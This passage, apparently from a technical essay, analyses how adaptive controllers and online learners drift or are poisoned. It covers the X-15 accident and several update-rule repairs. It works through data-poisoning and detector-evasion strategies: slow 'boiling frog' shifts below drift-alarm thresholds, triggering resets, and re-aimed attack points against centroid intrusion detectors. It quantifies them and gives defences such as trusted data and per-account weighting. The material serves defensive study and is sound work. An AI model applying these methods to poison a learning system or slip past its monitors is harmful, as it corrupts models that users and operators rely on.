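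Drift along such a line can stay invisible in the output for a long time, until the parameters reach values at which the model describes a plant that is almost impossible to control. The controller then makes violent moves based on this model, causing swings in the real output that engineers call bursting.

According to Hovd and Bitmead, a burst typically ends by itself because the violent moves excite the plant and produce informative data, which bring the estimates back to reasonable values. Then the drift starts again, so good output between bursts is weak evidence that the parameters are safe. A model that learns from its users could have the same problem if its operator tested it only on typical requests.

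### The X-15 crash

On 15 November 1967, the third X-15, an experimental rocket plane, broke apart during its descent, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only flight accident that killed crew aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* attributes the start of the accident to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment and lists the adaptive system as a contributor.

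In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstruct how that system worked. It monitored the control signal for oscillations at around 0.5 cycles per second, lowering the gain when they exceeded a threshold and raising it otherwise. This kept the gain as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two X-15s with fixed gains.

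During the fatal flight, the aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at Mach 5. The pilot recovered from the spin, but the aircraft then went into an inverted dive. The adaptive system began a sustained oscillation only at that point, which prevented further recovery. Dydek and colleagues simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulation reproduced the heading drift, the departure from the flight path and the oscillation, but not the recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller survived the same simulated fault. They conclude that it would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely, but one reconstructed failure is far too little evidence for that claim.

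In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) also blame instrument failures and their effect on the pilot's decisions. So the evidence links the crash to adaptation, but not to the slow drift that Rohrs and colleagues described. A sudden fault changed the aircraft, and the gain rule couldn't compensate for the change.

### Dead zone and projection

A dead zone stops the updates while the error is small. For the one-parameter plant, Sanei and French give the rule

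dθ̂/dt = 0 if |x| ≤ η, and μ·x² otherwise, with η = d_max/c

where d_max is a known upper limit on the disturbance. The width η follows from the formula for dV/dt, since V can increase only when x is smaller than d/c. Outside the dead zone, every update happens while V is falling. Narendra and Peterson prove for a wider class of plants that the total time spent adapting is then finite, so the parameters cannot keep growing.

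To set the dead zone, the designer has to know how large the disturbance can be. The dead zone also reduces accuracy, because the output is only guaranteed to come within η of its target, even if the disturbance later disappears. In Narendra and Peterson's simulation, their formula gave a dead zone of about 4.9 for a disturbance of amplitude 4. The simulated system also stayed bounded with a dead zone of 2, which produced a smaller output error than a dead zone of 5. They concluded that the formula generally gives a larger dead zone than necessary.

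Projection leaves the updates alone until a parameter reaches the edge of an allowed set:

dθ̂/dt = 0 if θ̂ is at its limit and the update points outwards, and μ·x² otherwise

Projection requires the designer to know a set that contains the true parameters, but not the size of the disturbance. If the disturbance vanishes, the output can still converge to zero. While the disturbance lasts, the estimate can drift to the edge of the set. In the one-parameter example with an upper limit of 2, the estimate reaches the limit after about 270 seconds and stays there, leaving a deviation of 0.05. With a limit of 30, projection has no effect for about ten days, and by then the controller has a very high gain.

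Sanei and French score the two repairs, the dead zone and projection, by the largest values of the deviation, the command and the command's rate of change. The dead zone performs better if the limit on the parameter is loose enough. Projection performs better if the parameter is sufficiently uncertain and the assumed limit on the disturbance is loose enough. In both cases, the ratio between the two scores can be arbitrarily large. The better choice depends on which of the two limits the designer knows more precisely.

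Miller proves a stronger result for projection in discrete time. The allowed set must be bounded and convex (it contains every straight line between two of its points), and every plant in it must be controllable. Projecting an estimate onto such a set never moves it further from the true parameters. With an update that divides by the full energy of the input, the effect of the starting state fades exponentially and the effect of noise is at most proportional to the noise, even without excitation. One version of the rule also skips any update whose error is larger than any parameters in the set could produce, since most of that error must come from a disturbance.

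### Leakage

Leakage adds a steady pull towards a fixed reference point θ_ref:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + correction from the data − a·[θ(t) − θ_ref]

where a is the leakage rate. Karafyllis and Krstic (2025), in *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, note that among the standard repairs to the update rule, only leakage needs no known limit on the parameters. What it does need is a reference point, and it biases the estimate towards that point. Hovd and Bitmead remark that the chosen reference would have to be lucky to describe the plant accurately.

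A small calculation shows both the protection and the cost. Let D be the displacement of one parameter, measured from a reference point that is also its correct value. At each step an attacker adds a constant push p, honest data remove a fraction g of the displacement, and leakage removes a fraction a:

D(t+1) = D(t) + p − g·D(t) − a·D(t)

The displacement stops changing when the push equals the two pulls combined, at D = p/(g+a). With p = 0.001 and g = a = 0.01, it settles at 0.05. Where honest data give no pull, it settles at p/a = 0.1. Without leakage either, the displacement grows by 0.001 at every step and reaches 10 after 10,000 steps.

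These values fit the LMS filter from earlier, where a step size of 0.01 and an input power of 1 give g = 0.01. If an attacker with a share ν of 5% adds an offset B of 2 to each of their measurements, then p = 0.01 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.001. Without leakage, the displacement is p/g = 0.1, the same as the bias νB in the forgetting filter.

Leakage also keeps the parameter from fully following a real change in the correct value. If the correct value moves by 1, honest data pull the parameter towards the new value with strength g while leakage pulls it back with strength a, and it settles g/(g+a) of the way there. When the two pulls are equal, the model follows only half of the change.

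| Leakage a | Displacement with honest pull | Displacement without honest pull | Share of a true change followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | no limit | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.091 | 1.00 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 9% |

In directions that honest data cover, leakage shrinks the effect of an attack and the response to real change by the same factor. Its benefit is in directions that honest data don't cover, where even a small amount limits a displacement that would otherwise grow without bound.

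Hovd and Bitmead's directional leakage takes advantage of this. It uses recent inputs to estimate which directions the data excite, applies the ordinary correction in those directions and applies leakage only in the others. In symbols,

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + P·(correction from the data) + r·P⊥·[θ_ref − θ(t)]

where P keeps the excited part of a vector, P⊥ keeps the rest and r is the leakage rate. In their two-parameter example, the estimates settled at a point on the line of correct steady outputs and no longer drifted noticeably. In the five-parameter example, noise still moved the estimates, but the drift disappeared. The method doesn't prevent bursts during start-up, and for that Hovd and Bitmead suggest adding projection. (With forgetting, the gain in unexcited directions also has to be capped, a problem that belongs to the next section.)

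### The repairs under a deliberate push

A dead zone must be wider than the disturbance, but an attacker chooses the size of the disturbance. If the dead zone ignores errors below 2, the attacker can send errors of 3. Widening the dead zone makes the model ignore more real changes, and the attacker can respond with larger errors unless something else limits the data.

A dead zone can even help the attacker. Suppose honest data are almost noise-free and the filter ignores errors below 0.5. The attacker's offset of 2 is above this threshold, so the filter still responds to it. Honest data produce an error equal to the parameter's displacement, so they cause no correction until the displacement passes 0.5. A push of 0.001 per step moves the parameter that far in 500 steps. Without the dead zone, honest data would have held the displacement at 0.1.

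Projection still keeps the parameters inside the allowed set, but an attacker can push them to its edge, so every point in the set has to be acceptable. In the Rohrs example, keeping k_y well above −17 would leave the loop stable at any fixed value in the allowed range. But finding the −17 limit requires knowledge of the fast dynamics that the model left out. Safe parameter values are much harder to identify for a large neural network. Miller's test for implausible errors removes crude attacks, though an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it.

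Leakage also survives, in a weaker sense. The displacement is finite but proportional to the push, so doubling p doubles it. A firm limit requires a cap on the push, for example by clipping each update and restricting the attacker's share. The attacker must also be unable to move the reference point. Suppose an operator resets θ_ref to the current parameters at every release. Where honest data give no pull, the attacker can gain another 0.1 each time, and leakage no longer limits the total. Where honest data do pull, each gain is half the one before, and the displacement approaches 0.1, the value it would reach without leakage. (Preference tuning of chat models often includes a similar pull towards a reference model, which a later section examines.)

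Directional leakage provides less of this protection because the data determine where the leakage applies. An attacker who sends many varied inputs in a neglected direction makes that direction look excited, which switches off the leakage there. Only the attacker's data then move the parameter in that direction. If the data always indicate the same false value, the parameter settles at that value. If the attacker keeps moving the false value ahead of the parameter, there is no limit to how far the parameter can drift.

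Another defence is to add strong test signals. Rohrs and colleagues thought that signals large enough to swamp the disturbance might be the only way to counter the drift they saw. For a model that learns from users, the equivalent would be trusted data on subjects that honest users rarely raise. In the leakage example, enough trusted data to give a pull of g = 0.01 would limit the displacement to 0.1 without any leakage, and the model could still follow real changes that the trusted data reflect.

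Karafyllis and Krstic's newer controller prevents drift without needing a known limit on the disturbance or the parameters. It raises a single gain only while the plant's deviation is above a chosen level. The controller acts more forcefully as the gain rises, so the deviation eventually falls below that level for any bounded disturbance, though the final gain depends on the disturbance's size. The method works because the command enters the plant at the same place as the disturbance and can overpower it. The controller doesn't estimate the parameters, so it offers no way to learn a correct value from data that an attacker has partly supplied.

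## Filters that change their memory or structure when the system changes

Any fixed forgetting factor is a compromise between lag and noise, and sudden changes make the compromise worse. If the true parameter in the one-parameter example jumps by 1, a filter with λ = 0.99 needs about 230 samples to remove 90% of the error. A filter with λ = 0.9 needs 22, but it lets through ten times as much noise even when nothing jumps. The best fixed λ balances lag and noise only on average, so engineers have also designed filters that alter themselves when the system appears to change. Such a structure update may shorten the memory, discard stored information or add parameters. The rule that triggers the update also gives an attacker a new target.

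### Forgetting driven by recent error

Bruce, Goel and Bernstein (2020), in *Convergence and Consistency of Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Rate Forgetting*, compute a new forgetting factor at every step from the size of the latest error e:

λ(t) = 1 / [1 + η·min(|e(t)|, γ)]

Here η sets the sensitivity and γ caps the effect of a large error. With both set to 1, as in their noise-free example, a filter that predicts perfectly forgets nothing, and an error of 1 or more halves the weight of all earlier data. They simulated a mass on a spring whose stiffness rose tenfold and whose damping fell to a hundredth at sample 100. The estimates reached the new values in about 10 samples. With a fixed λ of 0.99, they had still not reached them after 100.

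With measurement noise, the errors never vanish, so this rule would forget constantly. A second version therefore averages the squared errors over a window of about ten samples and forgets only when the square root of that average exceeds 1. It took roughly 30 samples to recover.

Bruce and colleagues prove that, with constant parameters, exciting inputs and no noise, the estimates converge to the true values however λ varies between 0 and 1. With noise, they still converge if the forgetting fades quickly enough, but a fixed λ below 1 never averages the noise out completely. These results describe what happens after the system's last change, not how well the filter tracks repeated changes. The proof for noisy data also needs forgetting factors that don't depend on the noise, but the rule in the example computes them from noisy errors.

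Cai and de Lamare (2013), in *Low-Complexity Variable Forgetting Factor Techniques for RLS Algorithms in Interference Rejection Applications*, designed a similar rule for mobile receivers. It averages the product of successive errors, so an isolated spike has less effect than a run of large errors, and it keeps λ between two fixed limits. Their formulas predict the average error under the usual statistical assumptions. The lower limit on λ is more useful against an attacker than the formulas are. If λ can't fall below 0.95, for example, an attacker can't shorten the memory to less than 20 samples.

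### Resetting the gain

A covariance reset replaces the gain matrix of RLS, which engineers usually call the covariance matrix, with a large preset one. A change detector's alarm can trigger the reset, or the designer can choose any other criterion. The reset leaves the parameter estimate unchanged but gives it very little weight. In the one-parameter example, cutting the accumulated information from 100 to 1 makes the next sample move the estimate by half of the error instead of 1%.

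Lai and Bernstein show that resets meet the first condition of the stability theorem in their general framework, as long as a reset never lowers the gain. The theorem's other conditions, including excitation, must still hold, and it doesn't cover whether the alarm goes off at the right moment. Cai and de Lamare warn that altering the gain matrix after a detected change makes the algorithm sensitive to disturbances and noise.

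### Gain growth and directional forgetting

Exponential forgetting lets the gain of RLS grow wherever no new data arrive, as the earlier example of 500 samples without input showed. The gain grows by a factor of 1/λ per step, so over 500 steps it rises about 150-fold at λ = 0.99 (1/0.99^500 ≈ 152) and more than a hundred-billion-fold at λ = 0.95. Engineers call this covariance windup.

Some growth in uncertainty is reasonable, because the parameter may have moved while no data were arriving. For the random walk with q = 0.0001 and r = 1, the Kalman filter's uncertainty grows by the right amount, which is q per silent step. After 500 such steps, the next sample should move the estimate by about 6% of the error. Exponential forgetting moves it about ten times as far.

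Exponential resetting lets the accumulated information decay towards a chosen floor instead of zero. Directional forgetting discards information only in the directions where new data arrive. The table compares these rules at λ = 0.99 when, after 500 steps without new data, someone sends a single measurement with an offset of 2 and an input of 1.

| Rule | Share of the error corrected | Displacement from one false sample |
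|---|---|---|
| Exponential forgetting | 61% | 1.21 |
| Exponential resetting, floor of 10 | 9% | 0.17 |
| Kalman filter for the random walk | 6% | 0.11 |
| Directional forgetting | 1% | 0.02 |

*SIFt-RLS* (Lai and Bernstein, 2024) gives a directional rule for any number of parameters. The algorithm first ignores any part of the input whose power is below a threshold ε. It then splits the information matrix into the part the current input concerns and the rest, and multiplies only the first part by λ. For example, an input of (1, 1, 0) gives information only about the sum of the first two parameters, so the filter discounts its earlier information about that sum and keeps the rest. Finally, it adds the new information and corrects the estimate.

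The largest entry of the gain along any direction provably never exceeds the larger of (1−λ)/ε and its starting value. This bound holds for every sequence of inputs, whereas exponential forgetting needs excitation to keep the gain bounded. When the parameters are constant and there is no noise, the estimation error also stays bounded without excitation, and it shrinks to zero exponentially if there is excitation.

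An attacker can still raise the gain up to that limit. Suppose λ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and the accumulated information in some direction is 100. The attacker sends 500 inputs of power 0.01 in that direction, all with correct answers. Each is just strong enough to trigger forgetting but adds almost no information, so the total falls to about 1.65. The next false sample of full strength then moves the estimate by 38% of the error. Directional forgetting therefore preserves old knowledge when no data arrive in that direction, but does not protect it from someone who deliberately sends weak data. It also preserves outdated knowledge, which it corrects slowly when data return after a long gap.

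### Adding parameters

An echo canceller with 500 coefficients can't represent an echo that arrives after 600 samples. Some filters therefore adjust their own length. They compare their recent error with the error they would have made without the last few coefficients, then lengthen if those coefficients help enough and shorten if they don't.

The many-parameter formula for LMS quantifies "enough". With constant parameters and uncorrelated inputs of power 1, each extra coefficient adds about μr/2 to the squared error, while leaving out a coefficient whose true value is c adds c². At μ = 0.01 and r = 1, a coefficient is worth including if its true magnitude exceeds about 0.07. This calculation covers average errors under ordinary noise, but an attacker who replays delayed sound can make a useless coefficient look valuable.

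A kernel filter grows by storing past inputs, each with a coefficient, in a list called its dictionary. Its prediction is the sum of the new input's similarities to the stored inputs, weighted by their coefficients. A common rule is to store a new input only if it is at least a set distance from every stored input, and some versions also require a large prediction error. If all inputs lie within a bounded region, the dictionary must eventually stop growing, because only finitely many points fit at that spacing.

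That limit can be far too large to help. With a spacing of 0.5, the dictionary holds at most 21 inputs on a line of length 10, but it can hold more than 16 trillion in a ten-dimensional box with sides of 10. A practical filter therefore needs a fixed cap on the number of entries, and if it makes room by deleting the oldest, an attacker can push out examples from honest users by sending unfamiliar inputs. The distance test checks only whether an input is new, so a new input can enter the dictionary with a wrong answer attached.

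### Setting off the trigger

A simplified error-driven filter might halve the weight of its old data whenever an error exceeds 1 and otherwise forget nothing. Suppose honest data are free of noise, and every twentieth sample comes from an attacker who adds an offset of 4. Without the halving, the displacement would settle at 0.2, which equals νB. With it, the displacement jumps to 0.38 after each false sample and falls back to 0.2 before the next. The halving also limits the filter to about 40 samples' worth of information, however long it runs.

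After a reset, a single sample can move the estimate further. If an attacker sets off the alarm in the earlier reset example and then supplies the next sample with an offset of 4, the estimate moves by 2, compared with 0.04 before the reset. If the filter forgets nothing, it then takes 98 honest samples to bring the displacement down to 0.04.

Many classifiers for data streams go further and replace the whole model when the data's distribution changes over time, which machine learning calls "concept drift". As *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes, a warning signal starts a buffer of recent data, on which a new classifier trains in the background. If a second signal confirms the change, the new classifier takes over. So anyone who can set off both signals and supply most of the data between the two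 signals can largely choose what the new classifier learns.

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of attack. Scattered false examples don't cause a false alarm, but they can slow or exaggerate the response to a real change. A coherent set of false examples, which looks like a new pattern, can cause a false alarm or cancel the response to a real change. It also evades outlier filters because its examples resemble one another. Korycki and Krawczyk propose a neural network that learns the stream's current properties and monitors its reconstruction error for a rising trend. Its training is designed to reduce the influence of corrupted examples. They report that the network is highly robust in their tests, but its design depends on an assumption about attackers, discussed next.

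### Staying below the trigger

A patient attacker can instead avoid the alarm by changing the data slowly. Suppose a detector compares the averages of two adjacent windows of 100 measurements, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Chance differences are typically about 0.14, so the operator sets the alarm at 0.7 to avoid false alarms. If the average rises by 0.001 per sample, the drift makes adjacent windows differ by only 0.1. After 2,000 samples the average has moved by 2, almost three times the sudden jump that would have set off the alarm.

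Comparing new data with a fixed window from the start would reveal this rise after roughly 700 samples. But slow, legitimate change would set off the same alarm, and moving the reference window forward to avoid this would remove the protection. Limiting individual values works better here. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data needs an offset of 40 to shift the average by 2, so capping the offset at 4 limits the rise to 0.2.

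*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known experiments on this strategy. The target was a network monitor that uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation in data. The monitor learns these patterns from a week of traffic and flags later traffic that doesn't fit them. The attacker wants to flood one route through the network without being flagged, so they first send junk traffic along that route. PCA then counts the extra variation as part of the normal pattern.

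The data were traffic measurements taken every five minutes on 54 links of Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites. Trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. When an attacker added enough junk traffic to raise the average on the route's links by 10% for one week, it missed 24%. In a "boiling frog" attack, the attacker increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, and the detector missed half of the floods. Each week's training data included slightly abnormal traffic, which made the next week's traffic look more normal to the detector.

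*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that an attacker who poisons the detector slowly needs much less junk data, and that the attack takes only moderately longer. In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues evaluate such attacks and develop a defence for the same kind of detector. They replace PCA with a method less sensitive to extreme values, which makes the poisoning much less effective.

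In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012) also used this strategy to defeat outlier checks in systems that estimate the delays between computers on a network. Its success depends on the detector, though. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) were able to poison neural networks that detect attacks on industrial equipment and keep learning, but found them apparently more robust than models in other fields.

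Some detectors also miss certain changes no matter how much data they have. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) prove exactly which changes a comparison of two windows misses with unlimited data. For adjacent sliding windows of equal length, it misses the changes that repeat with a period equal to that length. Each window then contains one full cycle, so both have the same mixture of data even though the data keep changing.

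Hinder and colleagues tested their constructed attacks on artificial streams of 1,000 samples with windows of 100, running a statistical test throughout each stream. In 90% of runs with a repeating change, the sliding-window detector's smallest p-value stayed above 0.27, which gives no evidence of change. A detector with a growing reference window found the same change almost every time. If both detectors run, an attacker must find a change that escapes both. Hinder and colleagues caution that their attacks may be numerically unstable, so small deviations from the exact pattern could reveal them.

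### When an attack looks exactly like a change

Better detectors can close such gaps, but Korycki and Krawczyk point to a more basic difficulty, which is that nobody can know in advance whether a change in the stream is real or the work of an attacker. For example, suppose honest measurements average 0, and then 5% of them rise by 4, so the correct average becomes 0.2. If the honest measurements had stayed the same and an attacker had added 4 to 5% of them, the stream would have identical statistics, but the correct estimate would still be 0.

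The data are the same under attack as after the honest change, so any rule that uses only the data must behave the same way in both cases. If it follows the change, it is wrong by 0.2 under attack, and if it ignores the change, it is wrong by 0.2 after the honest change. Moving halfway gives an error of 0.1 in both cases. No rule can guarantee less, because the distances from any estimate to 0 and 0.2 add up to at least 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. A better forgetting rule or a longer stream would not lower this minimum error.

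This argument applies only to changes that the attacker can imitate. Let the distance between two distributions be the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event, and suppose an attacker who controls a share ν of the stream may be present both before and after an honest change. The attacker can then hide or fake any honest change of distance up to ν/(1−ν), because the honest part of the stream has weight 1−ν and the attacker can account for a difference of at most ν.

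At ν = 5%, the limit is about 5.3%. If all honest measurements have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and shift together, the attacker can imitate a shift of up to about 0.13. To imitate a shift of 0.5, the attacker would need a share of about 16%. So when honest data are plentiful, a rule can in principle follow a large, widespread change and still reject an imitation by an attacker with a small share. Designing such a rule requires an upper limit on ν and a rough idea of how honest data are distributed.

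The limit reaches 100% at ν = 1/2, where an attacker can imitate any honest change. The relevant share is the attacker's share of the data on the affected subject. If 1% of honest data concern some subject and an attacker with a 5% share overall sends data on nothing else, 84% of the data on that subject come from the attacker. Even an attacker with a small overall share can therefore make real change and attack indistinguishable in directions that honest users rarely excite.

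Korycki and Krawczyk avoid the tie by assuming that attacks usually make up a small part of the stream and may come and go, while a real change becomes increasingly common. This assumption is plausible for many streams, but it can't be checked from the stream alone. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes that most detectors treat change as independent of the deployed classifier, even though an attacker's changes depend on it.

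### Information from outside the stream

If we know how honest data change, we can rule out some imitations of that change. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. A detector with one-day windows flagged weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly flagged the leak. They deliberately used a sliding window that couldn't detect the weekly cycle, because they expected that change. This works against an attacker who can't disguise an attack as the expected cycle.

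Trusted data can settle the tie. In the example where the correct average is either 0 or 0.2, an operator could collect 400 measurements from a source that the attacker can't influence. Their average would have a typical error of 0.05, so choosing 0.2 if it is above 0.1 and 0 otherwise would be wrong about 2% of the time. The measurements have to be recent and concern the affected subject, so frequent changes make this expensive by requiring new measurements each time. An attacker can exploit that expense, since Korycki and Krawczyk note that false examples use up an expert's time and budget even when the expert recognises every one.

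Knowing which account supplied each piece of data lets the operator limit the attacker's share by weighting accounts equally. Suppose the attacker's 5% of the data comes from 50 accounts out of 100,000. With equal weight per account, ν falls to 0.05% and an offset of 4 shifts the average by only 0.002. This protection works only while new accounts are hard to obtain. Equal weighting also makes the model slower to follow a real change that starts with a few very active users.

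Delay is a weaker defense on its own. An operator who waits before accepting a change defeats an attacker who gives up early, but if the attacker keeps sending the same data, it looks just as convincing after a month as after a day. Waiting is most useful when it gives other evidence time to arrive, such as expert labels, complaints or the discovery that many accounts belong to one person. Until then, the model keeps giving the old answer, which is a drawback if the change was honest.

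## An intrusion detector retrained on the traffic it inspects

A cap on incoming values protects a learner less well if the cap moves with the data. Some intrusion detectors for web servers have this weakness because they compare each new request with the average of those accepted so far. A request close enough to the average is accepted and becomes part of it, so an attacker who gradually shifts the average also changes what the detector will accept next. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) calculates how far such an attack can get.

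### The detector and the attack

The detector converts each request into a long list of numbers, the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space. It keeps the mean c of the requests it has learned from and raises an alarm when a new point x lies more than a fixed radius r from c. Otherwise it accepts x and updates c.

To keep the memory finite, Kloft and Laskov's "average-out" rule removes one copy of the current mean whenever it adds a point:

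c(t+1) = c(t) + [x(t) − c(t)]/n = (1 − 1/n)·c(t) + (1/n)·x(t)

This is exponential forgetting with λ = 1 − 1/n, so the window size n equals the memory length 1/(1−λ).

The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious request that now lies outside the sphere. They can send requests but can't alter stored data. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and always knows the current mean, because anyone who can watch the server's traffic can compute roughly the same mean. The displacement D is how far the mean has moved towards the malicious request, in radii. If that request starts 1.2 radii from the mean, the detector accepts it once D reaches 0.2.

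The detector rejects any request outside the sphere and does not learn from it, so the most effective poisoned request lies on the edge, on the line from the mean to the malicious request. When the mean moves, the sphere moves with it, and the attacker places the next request on the new edge. The error in each update is therefore r, however far the mean has already moved. In the earlier example of a forgetting filter, by contrast, the attacker added a fixed offset to honest measurements, and that offset moved the estimate less as the estimate approached the false value.

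### Infinite and finite memory

Suppose that all the traffic comes from the attacker. A detector that never forgets starts with n clean points, and the k-th attack point moves its mean by 1/(n+k) of a radius. After i attack points, the displacement is

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker therefore needs at least n·(e^D − 1) points to reach a displacement D. That number grows exponentially with D, because every point the attacker adds also makes the mean harder to move. Nelson and Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov call the result "surprisingly optimistic".

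Under the average-out rule, each attack point moves the mean by a full 1/n of a radius, so

D = i/n

and the displacement has no limit. With n = 1,000, an attacker who wants to move the mean by 3 radii needs 3,000 points, compared with about 19,000 if the detector never forgets. As in any forgetting filter, a larger n slows the attack and the response to honest changes equally. Kloft and Laskov reject infinite memory because the detector could then no longer adjust to changing traffic.

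Infinite memory would also add little protection against small displacements, because e^D − 1 is almost equal to D when D is small. To move the mean by 0.18 radii, the attacker needs 180 points against the forgetting detector and 197 against the one that remembers everything. None of the real exploits in Kloft and Laskov's tests needed a larger displacement.

### Other rules for removing old data

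A detector can also store its n most recent points and remove one whenever it accepts a new one. If it removes a point at random, the removed point is on average equal to the mean, so the expected displacement is again i/n.

Removing the oldest point is no safer, since the attacker knows in advance which point the detector will remove. A short calculation suggests that this rule is worse than average-out. For the first n steps, the detector removes only legitimate points from around the original mean, while the attacker adds each point one radius beyond the current mean. After n attack points, the mean has moved about e − 1, or 1.72, radii, compared with 1 under the average-out rule. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs about 1,700 points to move the mean 3 radii.

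Removing the stored point nearest to the new one looks more promising. The attack point then replaces a similar point, which should move the mean very little and preserve the variety of the stored data. To attack this rule, Kloft and Laskov divide the sphere into regions, each containing the part closer to one stored point than to any other. In each region, they find the spot where an attack point would move the mean furthest in the attack direction, then use the best spot overall.

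Simulations of this attack used 100 stored points from a Gaussian distribution, in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions, with 500 attack points per run. The displacement grew linearly in every case. In two dimensions it was comparable to that of a detector with infinite memory, but in 100 dimensions the nearest-point rule did worse than average-out.

The reason is that neighbours in a high-dimensional space are far apart. If n equal balls fill a sphere of radius r in d dimensions, each has a radius of about r·n^(−1/d). For 100 points, this is 0.1r in two dimensions, 0.75r in 16 and 0.95r in 100. An attack point can therefore be almost a full radius from the point that it replaces. (The calculation is only a rough average, because the regions around real points have irregular shapes.)

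Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at the Fraunhofer Institute FIRST in Berlin and drew a random sample of 2,950. For the malicious requests, they took 69 instances of 20 real exploits from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit, and adjusted them to look like the server's normal traffic. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained, which gives almost 17 million dimensions. About 250 combinations of these dimensions accounted for 99% of the variation in the honest traffic, and that is still enough dimensions for the nearest-point rule to be weak.

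An attacker can't send arbitrary points, because each point has to correspond to an actual string of bytes. Kloft and Laskov approximated the best points by joining pieces of ordinary requests, and describe how to hide such text in a part of the request that the server ignores. Against a nearest-point detector with n = 250, the attacker had to send roughly 5 to 88 requests (2% to 35% of n) before the detector accepted the exploit. The mean moved about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts, which Kloft and Laskov attribute to these approximations.

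### An attacker with a share of the traffic

In practice, honest requests keep arriving during an attack. Let each request come from the attacker with probability ν, independently of the others, and let honest requests have the original mean. For now, assume also that the detector accepts all of them. An attack point moves the mean forward by 1/n of a radius. An honest point moves it back, on average, by D/n. The expected change per request is therefore

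[ν − (1−ν)·D]/n

which is zero at D = ν/(1−ν). Starting from D = 0, the expected displacement after i requests is

E(D) = [1 − (1 − (1−ν)/n)^i] × ν/(1−ν)

and it never exceeds ν/(1−ν). The attacker can keep going forever without raising this ceiling. At ν = 0.05 it is 0.053 radii, and moving the mean by 3 radii would take 75% of the traffic.

The table compares the re-aimed attack with one that keeps sending the same point, one radius from the original mean.

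| Attacker's share ν | Displacement with a fixed false point | Displacement with re-aiming |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | no limit |

Watching the detector and adjusting the attack in response gains an attacker almost nothing when they supply a small share of the training data, but it matters a great deal once they supply half or more.

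As with the fixed offset, the memory length n affects only how fast the expected displacement approaches its limit. At ν = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the displacement reaches 90% of the limit after about 2,400 requests, of which about 120 come from the attacker. At n = 10,000, it takes ten times as many. Kloft and Laskov simulated 500,000 requests with ν = 0.05 and n = 100,000, and the average of ten runs followed the formula closely.

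The ceiling limits the average displacement, but the actual displacement fluctuates because requests arrive in random order. Kloft and Laskov bound the variance of the displacement, which late in the attack is at most about 1/[2n(1−ν)²]. At ν = 0.05 and n = 1,000, this allows a standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii, almost half the ceiling. At n = 100,000, the limit falls to 0.0024 radii. An attacker can wait for a favourable fluctuation and needs the detector to accept the exploit only once, so a longer memory does give some protection.

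To apply the ceiling to real exploits, Kloft and Laskov trained detectors on 1,000 honest requests and set the radius so that 0.1% of honest traffic would cause an alarm. They then measured how far outside the sphere each exploit lay. For an exploit D radii from the edge, the attacker must control at least D/(1+D) of the traffic, a share they call the critical value. The table lists four of the 20 exploits, and its last two columns apply the formulas for an attacker who controls all the traffic, with n = 1,000.

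| Exploit | Distance from the edge (radii) | Critical share | Points needed, finite memory | Points needed, infinite memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% | 58 | 60 |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% | 97 | 102 |
| Edirectory Host | 0.153 | 13.2% | 153 | 165 |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | 179 | 196 |

Fifteen of the exploits had critical shares between 13% and 15.2%, and the other five had shares below 10%. A server's safety depends on the lowest critical share among the exploits that would work on it, since the attacker can choose which one to use.

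Simulated attacks on the average-out detector agreed well with these values. The WebDAV attack failed when the attacker had 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, where the predicted threshold was 15.2%. The WebAdmin attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%, where the predicted threshold was 5.5%.

### A limit on false alarms

The ceiling of ν/(1−ν) depends on the detector accepting every honest request. As the mean moves, honest requests on the side it is moving away from fall outside the sphere. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the mean back, and the attacker's share of the accepted traffic rises. If enough honest requests are rejected, the attacker approaches full control and the ceiling disappears.

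Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule. If the probability of a false alarm on an honest request exceeds a limit α, the detector stops learning and returns to a safe earlier state. Under this rule, the expected displacement is at most

[ν + α(1−ν)] / [(1−ν)(1−α)]

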